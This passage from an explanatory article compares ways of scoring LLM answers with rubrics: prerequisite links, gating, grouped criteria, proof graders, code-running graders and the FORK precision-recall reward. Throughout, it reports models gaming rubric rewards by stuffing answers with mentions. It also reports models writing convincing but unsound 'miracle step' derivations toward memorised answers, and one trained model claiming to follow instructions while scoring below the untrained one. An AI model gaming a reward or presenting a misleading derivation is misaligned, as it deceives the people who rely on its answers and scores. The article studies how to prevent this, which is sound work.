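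Lv and colleagues also measured leakage, their term for how much false credit each method lets through. For every link where the grader scored the child at 0.5 or more and the parent below 0.5, they multiplied the child's share of the total positive weight by its remaining score, then averaged the results. The long dosing answer has three such links. Its leakage is (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3, or 0.117, under the flat sum and 0.05 under GEAR.

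In the experiment, leakage was 0.0922 with the flat sum, 0.0032 with GEAR and zero with hard gating. GEAR reduced leakage by 96.5%, much more than in the dosing example. A single strong link leaves at least a fifth of the credit, so most of the leaking credit must have come from activation links or from children with other failed criteria above them.

These figures are weak evidence that the removed credit was undeserved, because the measure uses the same links and grader scores as GEAR's reward, so GEAR is almost bound to do well on it. Better evidence comes from 300 cases that people labelled without seeing what each method did with them. Leakage on these fell from 0.082 with the flat sum to 0.010 with GEAR. On cases where the condition was satisfied, GEAR kept 65% of the child's credit and hard gating kept 23%. When the credit kept was measured automatically, it was only 27% for GEAR and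 19% for hard gating, so GEAR may also remove a good deal of credit that answers deserve.

### Who draws the links

A language model, Qwen3-8B, generated the links between criteria before training began, using the question and the rubric but none of the answers. It first assigned each criterion a role, such as core requirement or penalty, and then determined for each plausible pair whether one criterion depended on the other and how strongly. HealthBench rubrics had about 11 links for 11 criteria.

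Two people checked 180 of the links and found that 91.7% were valid. The model had chosen the right type for 87.3% of the valid links, so about 80% of those checked were both valid and correctly typed. They didn't look for links the model had missed, and a missing link leaves false credit in place.

A plausible link between criteria can also cancel a penalty that should apply. In the pregnancy example, the parent criterion is met when the answer mentions that the patient is pregnant, and the child criterion penalizes recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that overlooks the pregnancy and recommends the drug fails the parent, so the formula cancels the penalty. The penalty should depend on whether the patient is pregnant, not on whether the answer mentions it.

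### Why hard gating loses valid credit

Suppose an answer to the dosing question meets all eight criteria, but the grader wrongly rejects criterion 5. The flat sum gives it 80% instead of 100%. GEAR gives it 72%, because the error also reduces the credit for criteria 6 and 7. Hard gating removes that credit completely and gives 60%, as does the cap. A gate on the whole score gives 0.

Such errors add up when several criteria are essential. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a grader for questions about images. It was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but with about three criteria per answer, it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers. If a grader had a 5% chance of wrongly failing each essential criterion, a gate on three of them would give 14% of perfect answers a score of zero, and a gate on ten would do so to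 40%.

Yu and colleagues still use a gate in training. An answer gets no reward if it clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, but it can still earn some if it only partly meets one. Their full method beat ordinary training on checkable answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 tests. They didn't test the gate separately, so it is unclear whether the gate helped.

Lv and colleagues attribute the poor results of hard gating to noisy verdicts. Hard gating may also do poorly because it treats weak prerequisites as absolute, so it would remove too much credit even with a perfect grader. An experiment with harsher retention factors suggests that noise matters. When they reduced the factor for weak links to 0.13 and for strong links to almost zero, GEAR averaged 68.0 over the three tests, below its usual 72.6 but above the flat sum's 66.4 and hard gating's 64.0. The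 harsher version still used the grader's degree of confidence in each parent, while hard gating turned that confidence into a yes or no.

### Criteria that count only as a group

All-or-nothing rules did better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Without changing the criteria's wording, this raised the smaller medical model's appropriateness after training from 26.0 to 34.9 and its HealthBench score from 32.1 to 33.8. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit. It raised appropriateness to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

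Grouping removed much of the incentive to stuff answers even before any training. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the flat sum but lowered it by 0.3 with groups. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test had no penalty under the flat sum but lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric.

ProRubric may have had a better result than Lv and colleagues' hard gating because its grader reads a whole group of criteria and gives a single verdict, so no program multiplies the errors in separate verdicts. However, the studies also used different models and graders, and giving partial credit within each group worked about as well (36.3). The evidence therefore supports judging related criteria together more than making them all-or-nothing.

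The choice of groups can matter a great deal, because one superficial criterion in an essential group can undo the benefit of grouping. With criteria 1, 3, 4 and 5 of the dosing rubric in one group, criterion 2 (naming the formula) in another and the rest in a third, the short answer scores 60% and the long one 40%. If criterion 2 moves into the first group, the short answer fails that group and scores 0, while the long one scores 30%.

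### Choosing between a link and follow-through

Prerequisite links conflict with error carried forward, or follow-through. Follow-through gives the long answer three points for criterion 4, and GEAR's strong link removes 2.4 of them. An examiner would consider the three points fair credit for sound work, but Lv and colleagues would consider them false credit. The retention factor sets how much of this credit the answer keeps, from all of it at 1 to none at 0.

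The choice depends on what the score is for. Follow-through suits an examination, or a developer who wants to know which steps a model can do. If the score is meant to show whether a patient could rely on the answer, a correct step towards the wrong dose has no value, and a link or a gate works better.

Current evidence suggests that the graded link is safer for training. It reduces the reward for consistent but wrong answers without giving every failed attempt a zero. None of these experiments tested whether withholding follow-through credit slows a model's learning of long calculations, which is the drawback one would expect.

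An author can also decide whether to link each pair of criteria by asking whether the child would still help the reader if the parent were wrong. Advice to repeat the blood test might well help a man taking too much of the drug, since the test could reveal the problem, so the weak link from criterion 5 to criterion 6 is debatable. The link between the clearance and the dose band is much easier to defend if the reader is a patient.

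A rubric writer can handle some dependencies without a special formula by putting the condition in the criterion itself, for example "picks the lower dose band on the basis of a clearance of 25". Lv and colleagues tested this by adding the conditions to the child criteria and scoring with a flat sum. The average over both models and all three tests rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR, so rewording alone achieved more than half of the gain. Zhao and colleagues similarly avoid many dependencies by merging or splitting criteria that overlap or depend on one another until a grader can judge each independently.

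A report can also give more than one score. The verdicts are the same under every rule in the table, so a program can calculate both the long answer's 65% with follow-through and its 45% with links from one round of grading. A report can also leave the score unchanged and identify dangerous errors separately. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) uses a flag for safety-critical errors. Raters note the underlying error once and lower a second rating only if the error independently meets that rating's definition. This way, the long answer could keep its marks for method and still carry a warning that it recommends twice the right dose. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether different raters would apply the flag consistently.

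## Can a rubric grade the reasoning instead of the mention?

Gates, caps and links change how a program combines verdicts, but a criterion that checks only for a mention still rewards a mention. A rubric writer can also change the criterion itself. The table shows criteria of three different strengths for the same point.

| The answer ... | Legal memo | Physics solution |
|---|---|---|
| mentions X | mentions the limitation period | says that one has to find the magnitude of the velocity |
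| states X correctly | says that the limitation period is three years | says that the speed is the square root of the sum of the squared components |
| uses X to establish Y | counts three years from the breach and concludes that the claim is too late | applies the Pythagorean theorem to the velocity components to get the speed |

A memo can give the right period but count it from the day the parties signed the contract. Such a memo would meet the criteria in the first two rows but fail the one the client depends on.

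The legal criteria are invented, but the physics ones follow a real case. In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024), the researchers told a model grader that a student must apply the theorem to the components, and that just writing "obtain the magnitude" doesn't count. Explanations like these clearly improved the grading when they addressed mistakes the grader had made. Explanations an expert wrote without seeing those mistakes helped very little, and too much explanation sometimes made the grading worse.

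In the dosing rubric, criteria 3, 4 and 5 could become one criterion worth 10 points, "recommends 50 mg because the clearance is 25". The short answer would keep its 60%, and the long one would fall from 65% to 50%. But if the criterion also required the written calculation, the short answer would drop to 10%, because it gives the clearance without the calculation. A criterion about reasoning can lower a correct answer's score for leaving out steps, so the rubric writer has to decide how many steps the reader needs to see.

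Such a criterion can also be too narrow. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a system that grades programming assignments. In one assignment, students remove a feature from a predictive model, retrain it and compare the results. Criteria drawn from the instructor's solution tend to require the instructor's choices, such as removing the number-of-bedrooms feature. A second model call therefore rewrites the criteria to accept any reasonable choice, and the student's comparison only has to fit the feature they removed. *ARES* (2026), which generates rubrics for training, similarly instructs its rubric writer to describe a concept or reasoning step rather than require particular words.

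### The unit of credit

Nagl proposes that law examiners give credit for arguments and for legal requirements met, not for bare results. If a criterion rewards only the conclusion "the claim is too late", a guess can earn full marks while a candidate who argues well for the opposite gets nothing. Giving that candidate nothing would be unfair, and in Germany it would also be unlawful, because examiners there may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. They may still give it fewer points if the argument is weak.

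Suppose the parties negotiated for months, and lawyers disagree about whether such talks pause the limitation period. A criterion similar to Nagl's would be "decides whether the talks paused the period and gives a reason based on the facts". The grader would accept either conclusion but check whether the facts support it. This kind of criterion wouldn't work for the dosing question, where only one of the two doses is right.

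Mehta and colleagues similarly advise splitting criteria only down to the smallest meaningful unit, which is often larger than the smallest unit a grader can check. They contrast their rubrics with IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 kinds of constraints that a program can verify, such as word counts and forbidden characters. A model can pass some IFEval tasks by writing nonsense that avoids commas and the letter "c".

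They also describe a user who asks for help with their Spanish while summarising an economics article in fluent Spanish. A criterion based on a literal reading of the request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Their rubric writers therefore read several answers and put the user's aim into their own words before writing any criteria.

After training on 1,000 tasks with such rubrics, a small model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on new tasks and improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside benchmarks. These gains are measured against the same model before this training, so they support training with expert rubrics but don't show how much the rule about units contributed.

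### Right answers from invalid derivations

Mathematics is a good place to test whether a rubric can grade reasoning, because competent people can usually agree on whether a step follows. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with a version of Qwen3-4B trained with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Four annotators then looked for solutions with a correct answer but an unsound derivation, and found six kinds of fault.

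| Fault | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | 34 | divides by x without checking that x isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes |
| Rule from a few cases | 21 | tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for every n |
| Miracle step | 21 | after some confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the largest area |
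| Harmless error | 15 | finds -5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

These faults differ in seriousness. A teacher might take one mark off for the unchecked zero and give no marks for the crossed-out sixes. But a rubric whose only criterion is "gives the correct answer" passes every one of these solutions.

Stronger models made the same mistakes. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which every correct answer from the small model had an unsound derivation. They found unsound derivations in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The rates are probably lower on ordinary problems, which aren't selected for this weakness. Newer models have since replaced all four.

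As a remedy, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem. The rubrics required, for example, that a solution check the conditions of each operation and connect its steps explicitly, and they were meant to accept any valid method. A small grader, trained to imitate Gemini's scores, then used the rubric to give the whole solution a single rating from 0 to 10, rather than adding up points for each criterion.

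The grader was useful but far from perfect. Of the correct answers it rated 0, 98.2% had an unsound derivation, compared with 17.6% of those it rated 10.

Mang and colleagues then trained the same base model again, using this rating as the reward instead of the check on the final answer. They tested both versions on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeded.

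| Problems solved on AIME 2024 | Trained on final answers | Trained on the rubric rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Correct answer and sound derivation | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations, which have more opportunities for mistakes.

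Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the grader, and judged whether the derivations were sound, which could favour the new model. Human checks found that its judgements were accurate and showed no sign of favouring the new model. The first row of the table is still better evidence, because counting correct final answers doesn't require Gemini's judgement. But one success in 1,024 attempts is weak evidence of how often a single answer is right. It is also unclear whether the rubrics or Gemini's skill produced the gain, because Mang and colleagues couldn't afford to have Gemini score solutions without a rubric.

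### Grading whole proofs

Many problems have no final answer to check, only a proof. If someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify every step. For proofs in ordinary prose, the grader has to read the argument and judge it.

ProofGrader, the o3-based grader from Ma and colleagues that sometimes penalised one flaw twice, shows how much guidance a grader needs to assess reasoning. Its mark schemes state what each part of a proof must establish and what earns no credit. For one olympiad problem, the scheme explicitly gives zero for "merely stating theorems" and for giving only specific examples.

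Ma and colleagues measured what each kind of guidance added. The figures are the average difference between o3's score, from a single reading, and the experts' score on the 0-to-7 scale.

| What the grader received | Average error |
|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 |
| Also a reference solution | 1.33 |
| Also a mark scheme | 1.07 |
| Also both | 0.96 |

Without any guidance, o3 gave the worst proofs, those that deserved 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too many. With both documents, the median of five o3 scores was within one point of the experts' score in 77.7% of cases. When more than one expert marked the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other in 87.5% of cases.

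The grader was also good at choosing between proofs. Given 16 attempts at each of 29 problems, it picked proofs that experts scored at 4.14 on average. A grader that could only label proofs "correct" or "incorrect" picked proofs that averaged 2.48, and perfect choices would have averaged 4.62.

Surface features still misled ProofGrader. When it gave too many points, the proof had often copied the structure of the mark scheme or used sophisticated techniques while its central claims were false. Basing the mark scheme on reasoning makes such mistakes less common, but a grader can still give points to a flawed argument because it looks like a sound one.

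Two studies from the second half of 2026 show the current state of proof grading. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models a reference solution and asked, in effect, whether a proof deserved at least 6 of 7 points. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% of the time, a difference well within chance. GPT-OSS-120B costs about a hundredth as much. Because humans failed most of the proofs, failing every one would have given 71.5% agreement.

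Grayzel also tried passing a proof only if three cheap models all passed it. In a test on 1,000 proofs, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs this rule passed, and the rule rejected 22% of the proofs the humans had passed.

Models grade less well when errors are subtle and the exact score matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to six olympiad problems and planted errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points. They measured agreement using weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. Two experts reached 0.76. All the models scored below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a mark scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them.

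Their own method had a model argue for each possible score and then judge which case was fairest. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.63 with this method, compared with at most 0.50 with the others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four models they tried it on, stayed at 0.66. The test has only 48 solutions, so small differences mean little.

Research-level proofs add another difficulty, because a true result may not apply where the proof uses it. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from published work in applied mathematics. In this benchmark, a result that needs extra conditions counts as complete only if the proof establishes them or the task allows them. In one example, an AI agent had a valid bound that held only near the optimum, so it had to show that the algorithm's whole path stays in that region before using the bound. On 51 tasks with 331 hidden checkpoints,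 the agent scored 75 out of 100 but completed only 20 proofs.

### Fields without agreed steps

All of these graders do better when someone has already worked out what a good proof must contain. Olympiad organisers publish solutions that a mark scheme can be based on. Ospanov and colleagues point out that no such documents exist for reviewing a new theorem or for open-ended scientific work, and that the problem of writing a good mark scheme without a reference solution is still unsolved.

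Law has reference solutions but less agreement about which steps are necessary. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar examination essays in which three examiners read the same answers differently because the marking rules did not cover a point. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible. In a German benchmark, a model grader with a reference solution disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results that candidates had reached differently from the reference solution. A validity criterion applied this way would penalize independent reasoning, which it should reward.

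A correct reference isn't always enough, either, as the high marks for the failed Polish judgments show.

In medicine, whether a conclusion follows is often a matter of degree. One doctor may recommend a treatment based on two mediocre trials and the patient's wishes, while another may reasonably want more evidence. The dosing question is easier than most medical questions because the clearance and the threshold determine the dose. The results from mathematics probably apply to calculations like this. For advice that depends on weighing evidence, those results show at most that a grader needs a detailed description of a good argument, and experts may be unable to agree on one.

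### Graders that run code

A grader can run code as well as read the answer. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a small grader called ReVeR that can write and run short Python programs before giving its verdicts. One part of the system writes a rubric from the question, without seeing any answers. It divides the rubric into hard rules, which an answer meets or fails, and principles, which are scored from 0 to 100. The grader then runs code to check anything a program can compute from the answer's text, such as a word count, a forbidden term or a sum.

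The score is the number of hard rules met plus a fraction below 1 for the principles, so good style cannot make up for a broken rule. But all hard rules count equally, so if "uses headings" and "recommends 50 mg" were both hard rules, meeting either would earn the same point.

ReVeR, which has 4 billion parameters, was more accurate on average than graders twice its size at predicting which of two answers people preferred. Those graders use rubrics to compare answers side by side. ReVeR's lead was clearest on instruction-following, where many requirements are mechanical. The systems differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much running code contributed to ReVeR's lead.

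Models trained with ReVeR's scores also did better overall than models trained with the larger graders. Of those larger graders, the one that predicted preferences most accurately still rewarded a surface feature. The model trained with it claimed to have followed the instructions but scored below the untrained model on IFEval.

Code helps with only part of the problem. Liu and Wang's grader still judges relevance and the quality of reasoning by reading. In the dosing case, a program that checked the long answer's arithmetic would confirm that 3,600 / 72 is 50. It would catch the mistake only if the grader had it repeat the calculation with the creatinine given in the question. Checking facts from outside the question requires a different tool, such as the web search that Farrow and colleagues tested on medical answers.

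### The cost in agreement and expertise

One objection to validity criteria is that graders will disagree about them, which is why rubric writers avoided them. *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in graph theory, provides some evidence for this. Experts classified the error in each faulty proof, and kappa between two of them was 0.52 to 0.57. On one topic, the experts labeled errors as invented content where the model grader labeled them as the wrong algorithm, possibly because the grader missed subtle errors in definitions.

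But criteria written to be objective don't necessarily produce much higher agreement. On PRBench, kappa between two experts was 0.589. Naming the type of an error is harder than answering yes or no, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they don't suggest that judging validity greatly reduces agreement. Nagl adds that coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information.

The need for expert time is a more serious objection. For one set of Chinese legal tasks that Nagl reviews, experts spent about three hours building each task and its rubric. Models can write a first draft, and experts judged about 85% of the mark schemes in Ma and colleagues' collection to be reasonable, but those schemes started from published solutions. According to Nagl, generated rubrics in law are still worse than those written by experts.

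A good rubric lets expert work done once be reused to grade many answers. Mang and colleagues estimate that Gemini would need about 200 calls per problem to judge every step directly, given ten solutions of twenty steps each. Writing the rubric takes one call, and a much smaller model can then do the grading.

### When splitting a judgement makes it worse

A more basic objection is that dividing a judgement into criteria can make it less accurate, whatever the criteria are. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared several ways of using a model to grade four sets of work that experts had scored. In the simplest, the model read the whole rubric and gave one score. The table compares this method with splitting the judgement, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Errors are average distances from the experts' score, as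 a percentage of the scale.

| Work graded | How the judgement was split | Error, one score | Error, split | Models (of 5) that did better with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | smaller criteria that a model derived from the rubric | 13.4 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Answers to harmful requests | smaller criteria that a model derived from the rubric | 9.8 | 23.5 | 0 |
| Biology answers | experts' items, one at a time | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3 |
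| Orders for DNA sequences | experts' items, one at a time | 3.8 | 8.6 | 0 |

The single score did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons. All three exceptions involved weaker models grading biology answers, which had up to 22 items each. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models handle so many items at once less reliably.

The results don't show that grading by criteria is itself a mistake. In the biology task, the model also used the experts' list when giving a single score, and the difference was whether it considered the items together or separately. For essays and harmful requests, a model broke a rubric written by people into smaller criteria, and a program set their weights using artificial examples. A person reviewed the result, but a poor breakdown or poor weights may still explain part of the loss. Whether an answer complied with a harmful request is also nearly a single yes-or-no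 question, so dividing it has little benefit. The five models Dev and colleagues tested are now old, and none reasons at length before answering.

Other evidence points in the same direction, though. Ma and colleagues had o3 decide whether a proof was correct and list its errors, then score it. Its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.07, while the weaker o4-mini improved from 1.37 to 1.25. In a study of lawyers that Nagl reviews, practising attorneys compared answers written at three levels of quality. Their side-by-side choices had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with only 0.15 for their rubric scores. The researchers had created the three levels by instructing a model, so the answers differed in every respect at once, which favours judging by overall impression.

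Accuracy is only one reason to use criteria. They also show a writer what to fix and give a candidate reasons to contest, while a lawyer's preference for one memo over another does neither. A grader can keep these advantages by reading the whole answer against the whole rubric and explaining its score criterion by criterion. A criterion such as "uses X to establish Y" suits this approach better than separate items for X and Y because it keeps the connection between them.

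### When the reasoning came after the answer

Even a grader that judged every derivation perfectly would be judging only the written reasoning, which may not be how the model reached its answer. Mang and colleagues tested this by making their small model give only a final answer, without any working. The correct answer was among the model's 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers in the AIME competition run from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time.

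The correct answer appeared more often for problems on which the model had written a miracle step (83%) than for those with other faults (63%). Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers and jumped to them when its derivation failed, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. If they are right, rewarding better derivations could teach a model either to derive the answer or to write a more convincing derivation of an answer it had already memorised.

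The difference matters to a hospital that wants to know what the model will do with the next patient, whose numbers the model has never seen. It doesn't matter for a valid proof, which is valid however its author found it, or for a patient whose dose follows from a correct calculation.

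## Can charging for wrong or needless content stop criterion stuffing?

Suppose someone asks a librarian for books on a topic. Recall is the share of the relevant books that the librarian brings, and precision is the share of the books brought that are relevant. A librarian who brings the whole collection gets perfect recall.

A flat sum of presence-based criteria measures recall, the weighted share of the wanted content that an answer contains. It does not measure precision, the share of the answer's content that is both correct and needed.

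Some penalties are cruder. A length correction penalizes every character, whatever the text says. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, penalizes wordiness instead. A model grader rates how concise the solution is from 0 to 10, and each point below 10 takes 10% off the score, up to half of it. This spares a long solution that needs its length, but the grader judges the text only as a whole, and a concise false statement loses no points under this penalty.

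### How FORK scores an answer

Ryu and colleagues designed a training reward called FORK that judges an answer sentence by sentence:

1. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. A grader decides which criteria the answer meets. The weighted share is the recall, which equals the flat sum when all the weights are positive.
3. For each criterion met, the grader lists the units that address it. They share one point of credit equally, and a unit that addresses several criteria collects credit from each.
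4. The grader sets a threshold for that answer. Units with at least that much credit count as needed.
5. The grader separately decides whether each unit is factually correct. Precision is the number of units that are both needed and correct, divided by the number of all units.

Sharing credit among sentences that repeat a point leaves each with less. If three sentences all state that kidney function sets the dose, each gets a third of a point. With a threshold of 0.5, none counts as needed, not even the first. With a threshold of 0.25, all three pass, but the grader is instructed to remove the later two as duplicates.

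FORK combines precision and recall in a weighted harmonic mean:

F = (1 + β²) x precision x recall / (β² x precision + recall)

When β is 1, precision and recall count equally, and the score is called F1. A larger β gives recall more weight. Unlike an ordinary average, a harmonic mean stays low if either one is low. When Ryu and colleagues trained with the ordinary average, recall was only 26.2%, compared with 32.5% under F1, because the model could make up for missing content by being precise.

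### The two dosing answers

The short answer to the dosing question has three sentences, all needed and correct, so its precision is 1. Suppose the long answer has 20 units, half of them needed and correct.

short answer: 2 x 1 x 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

long answer: 2 x 0.50 x 0.65 / (0.50 + 0.65) = 0.57

The correct answer now wins clearly. The long one would regain the lead only if β were above about 2.8.

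Under the length correction, the long answer could also get ahead if it were cut to 1,000 characters and kept every mention. That doesn't work under F1 scoring. If the answer is cut to six sentences, two of which give the wrong clearance and the wrong dose, it has a precision of 4/6 and an F1 of 0.66.

Penalizing wrong or needless content reduces the gain from stuffing but doesn't always remove it. Under F1, a useless sentence lowers the long answer's score by about 0.016, while a correct one that meets a new two-point criterion raises it by about 0.052. Adding a sentence therefore raises the expected score if its chance of meeting such a criterion is above 23%. For the short answer, the chance has to be above 53% because a useless sentence lowers the score more. A stock warning that most medical rubrics reward would still be worth including in every answer.

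### What FORK did in training

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the medical part of RubricHub to try to reverse the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues had found, in which judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. GPT-5.4 graded the results. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. All figures except length are percentages.

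| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length in characters | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 46.6 | - | 2,432 | - |
| Flat sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 | 7.1 |
| Two universal criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 | 18.5 |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 | 6.3 |
| Criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 | 22.1 |
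| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 | 71.6 |
| F1, grader asked directly what is needed | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 4,312 | 63.4 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 | 74.1 |

FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than the flat sum's, but their recall was about three points lower. With β at 1.25, recall was 35.8%, the same as with the flat sum, and the answers were still 2.1 times shorter.

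According to the paper's abstract, the win rate rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on RubricHub and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. The lower figures are for the method that adds criteria during training, the best of the rewards based only on coverage. The improvement over the ordinary flat sum is larger, from 3.1% on RubricHub and 7.1% on HealthBench.

The flat-sum model had learned some odd habits that the FORK model did not show. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the flat-sum model repeatedly answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, and started over. On a calculus problem, it found the correct value and then added a verification step that contradicted it.

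On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 for the untrained model, 3.77 after flat-sum training and 4.81 after FORK. With FORK, completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73 and the overall rating from 4.94 to 5.20. FORK therefore made answers more complete without the usual loss of accuracy, but it didn't make them more accurate than before training.

The gains were smaller in science, where flat-sum training had done less harm. The win rate was 38.6% with the flat sum and 61.5% with FORK. On ResearchQA, a separate test of questions from research fields, the win rate rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, though recall fell from 64.4% to 58.9%.

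### Why the other repairs did less

The two universal criteria barely helped, even though they required almost exactly what FORK measures, namely that every part of the answer be needed and every claim be correct. A likely reason is that each is a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. An answer with one false claim fails just like an answer with ten, so the model gains nothing by removing nine of them. The two criteria also compete with many others, since the medical rubrics average about 30 criteria.

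Increasing the weight of absence-based criteria left precision slightly below the flat sum's. A heavier weight does nothing about faults that no criterion mentions.

The method of adding criteria during training compares the model's current answers with the untrained model's and writes new criteria from the differences. It had the highest recall in the table, but its answers were almost as long as the flat sum's. Zhang and colleagues had more success refining criteria before training, by comparing strong answers. In their health experiment, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from the same family rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the refined ones. But the judge was again the model that wrote the rubrics, and these win rates aren't comparable with FORK's because the opponent was different.

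The strongest alternative to FORK was the overall-preference reward. A grader compares the new answer with the untrained model's on coverage, correctness and necessity, and the reward is 1 if the grader prefers the new answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. This came within three points of FORK's win rate on both tests, so much of FORK's gain in win rate doesn't require scoring individual sentences. FORK had a clearer advantage in how much of the rubric it covered, with a recall of 32.5% against 27.5%.

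The contribution of credit sharing is also uncertain. In a simpler version of the reward, the grader judges directly whether each unit is needed. This version's win rate on RubricHub was 24 points below FORK's, but when Ryu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different judging prompt, the two versions scored 84.6% and 84.8%. The wording of the prompt changes the ranking of ways to measure precision, but not the finding that precision helps.

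### Hiding criteria instead of charging

Rubric dropout takes fewer resources and doesn't penalize wrong or needless content. Yang and colleagues hide a random part of each rubric at every training step, always keeping at least three criteria. They score all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable. An easy trick for satisfying one criterion then no longer earns a reward every time.

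Dropout doesn't change which answers the rubric favours on average. If training drops each criterion half the time, the long dosing answer's one-point lead over the short one becomes half a point on average. Every other difference also halves, and the usual division by the standard deviation largely restores the scale. Dropout does add noise, and it adds the most to answers whose lead depends on a single heavy criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

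GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3-8B's answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. The table gives Claude's scores. "Late training" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Dropout | Peak | Late training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

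Dropout slowed the decline after the peak but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than letting the dropout run continue. But finding the peak requires a stronger grader, and Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Dropout needs no extra grading, which makes it attractive to developers who can't afford the stronger grader. In the medical runs, hiding 20% to 50% of the criteria helped, but hiding 60% lowered the late score by half a point.

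Duplicate criteria weaken the method, because dropping each of three duplicates independently half the time removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping them together, which added another 0.8 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.5 on ResearchQA.

Most of these results come from single runs, and scores can vary a lot between runs. Two medical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the same independent dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The two-point gain on HealthBench Hard could therefore be chance. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is less likely to be chance, especially as dropout helped there at all three model sizes. Ryu and colleagues didn't include dropout in their comparison, so it is unclear how it compares with FORK or whether the two would work better together.

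### Precision and recall in legal answers

Precision is also useful for testing models. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes DeCE, a method that scores legal answers separately for precision and recall. Attorneys wrote 224 questions about US law, each with a reference answer divided into required and merely helpful information. To measure recall, a model turns the required information into criteria and checks the answer against them. To measure precision, it splits the answer into its claims and cited authorities and checks each against the whole reference. In an example about malpractice suits in Minnesota, the reference supported four of the answer's six elements, for a precision of 0.67, and the answer met three of four criteria, for a recall of 0.75.

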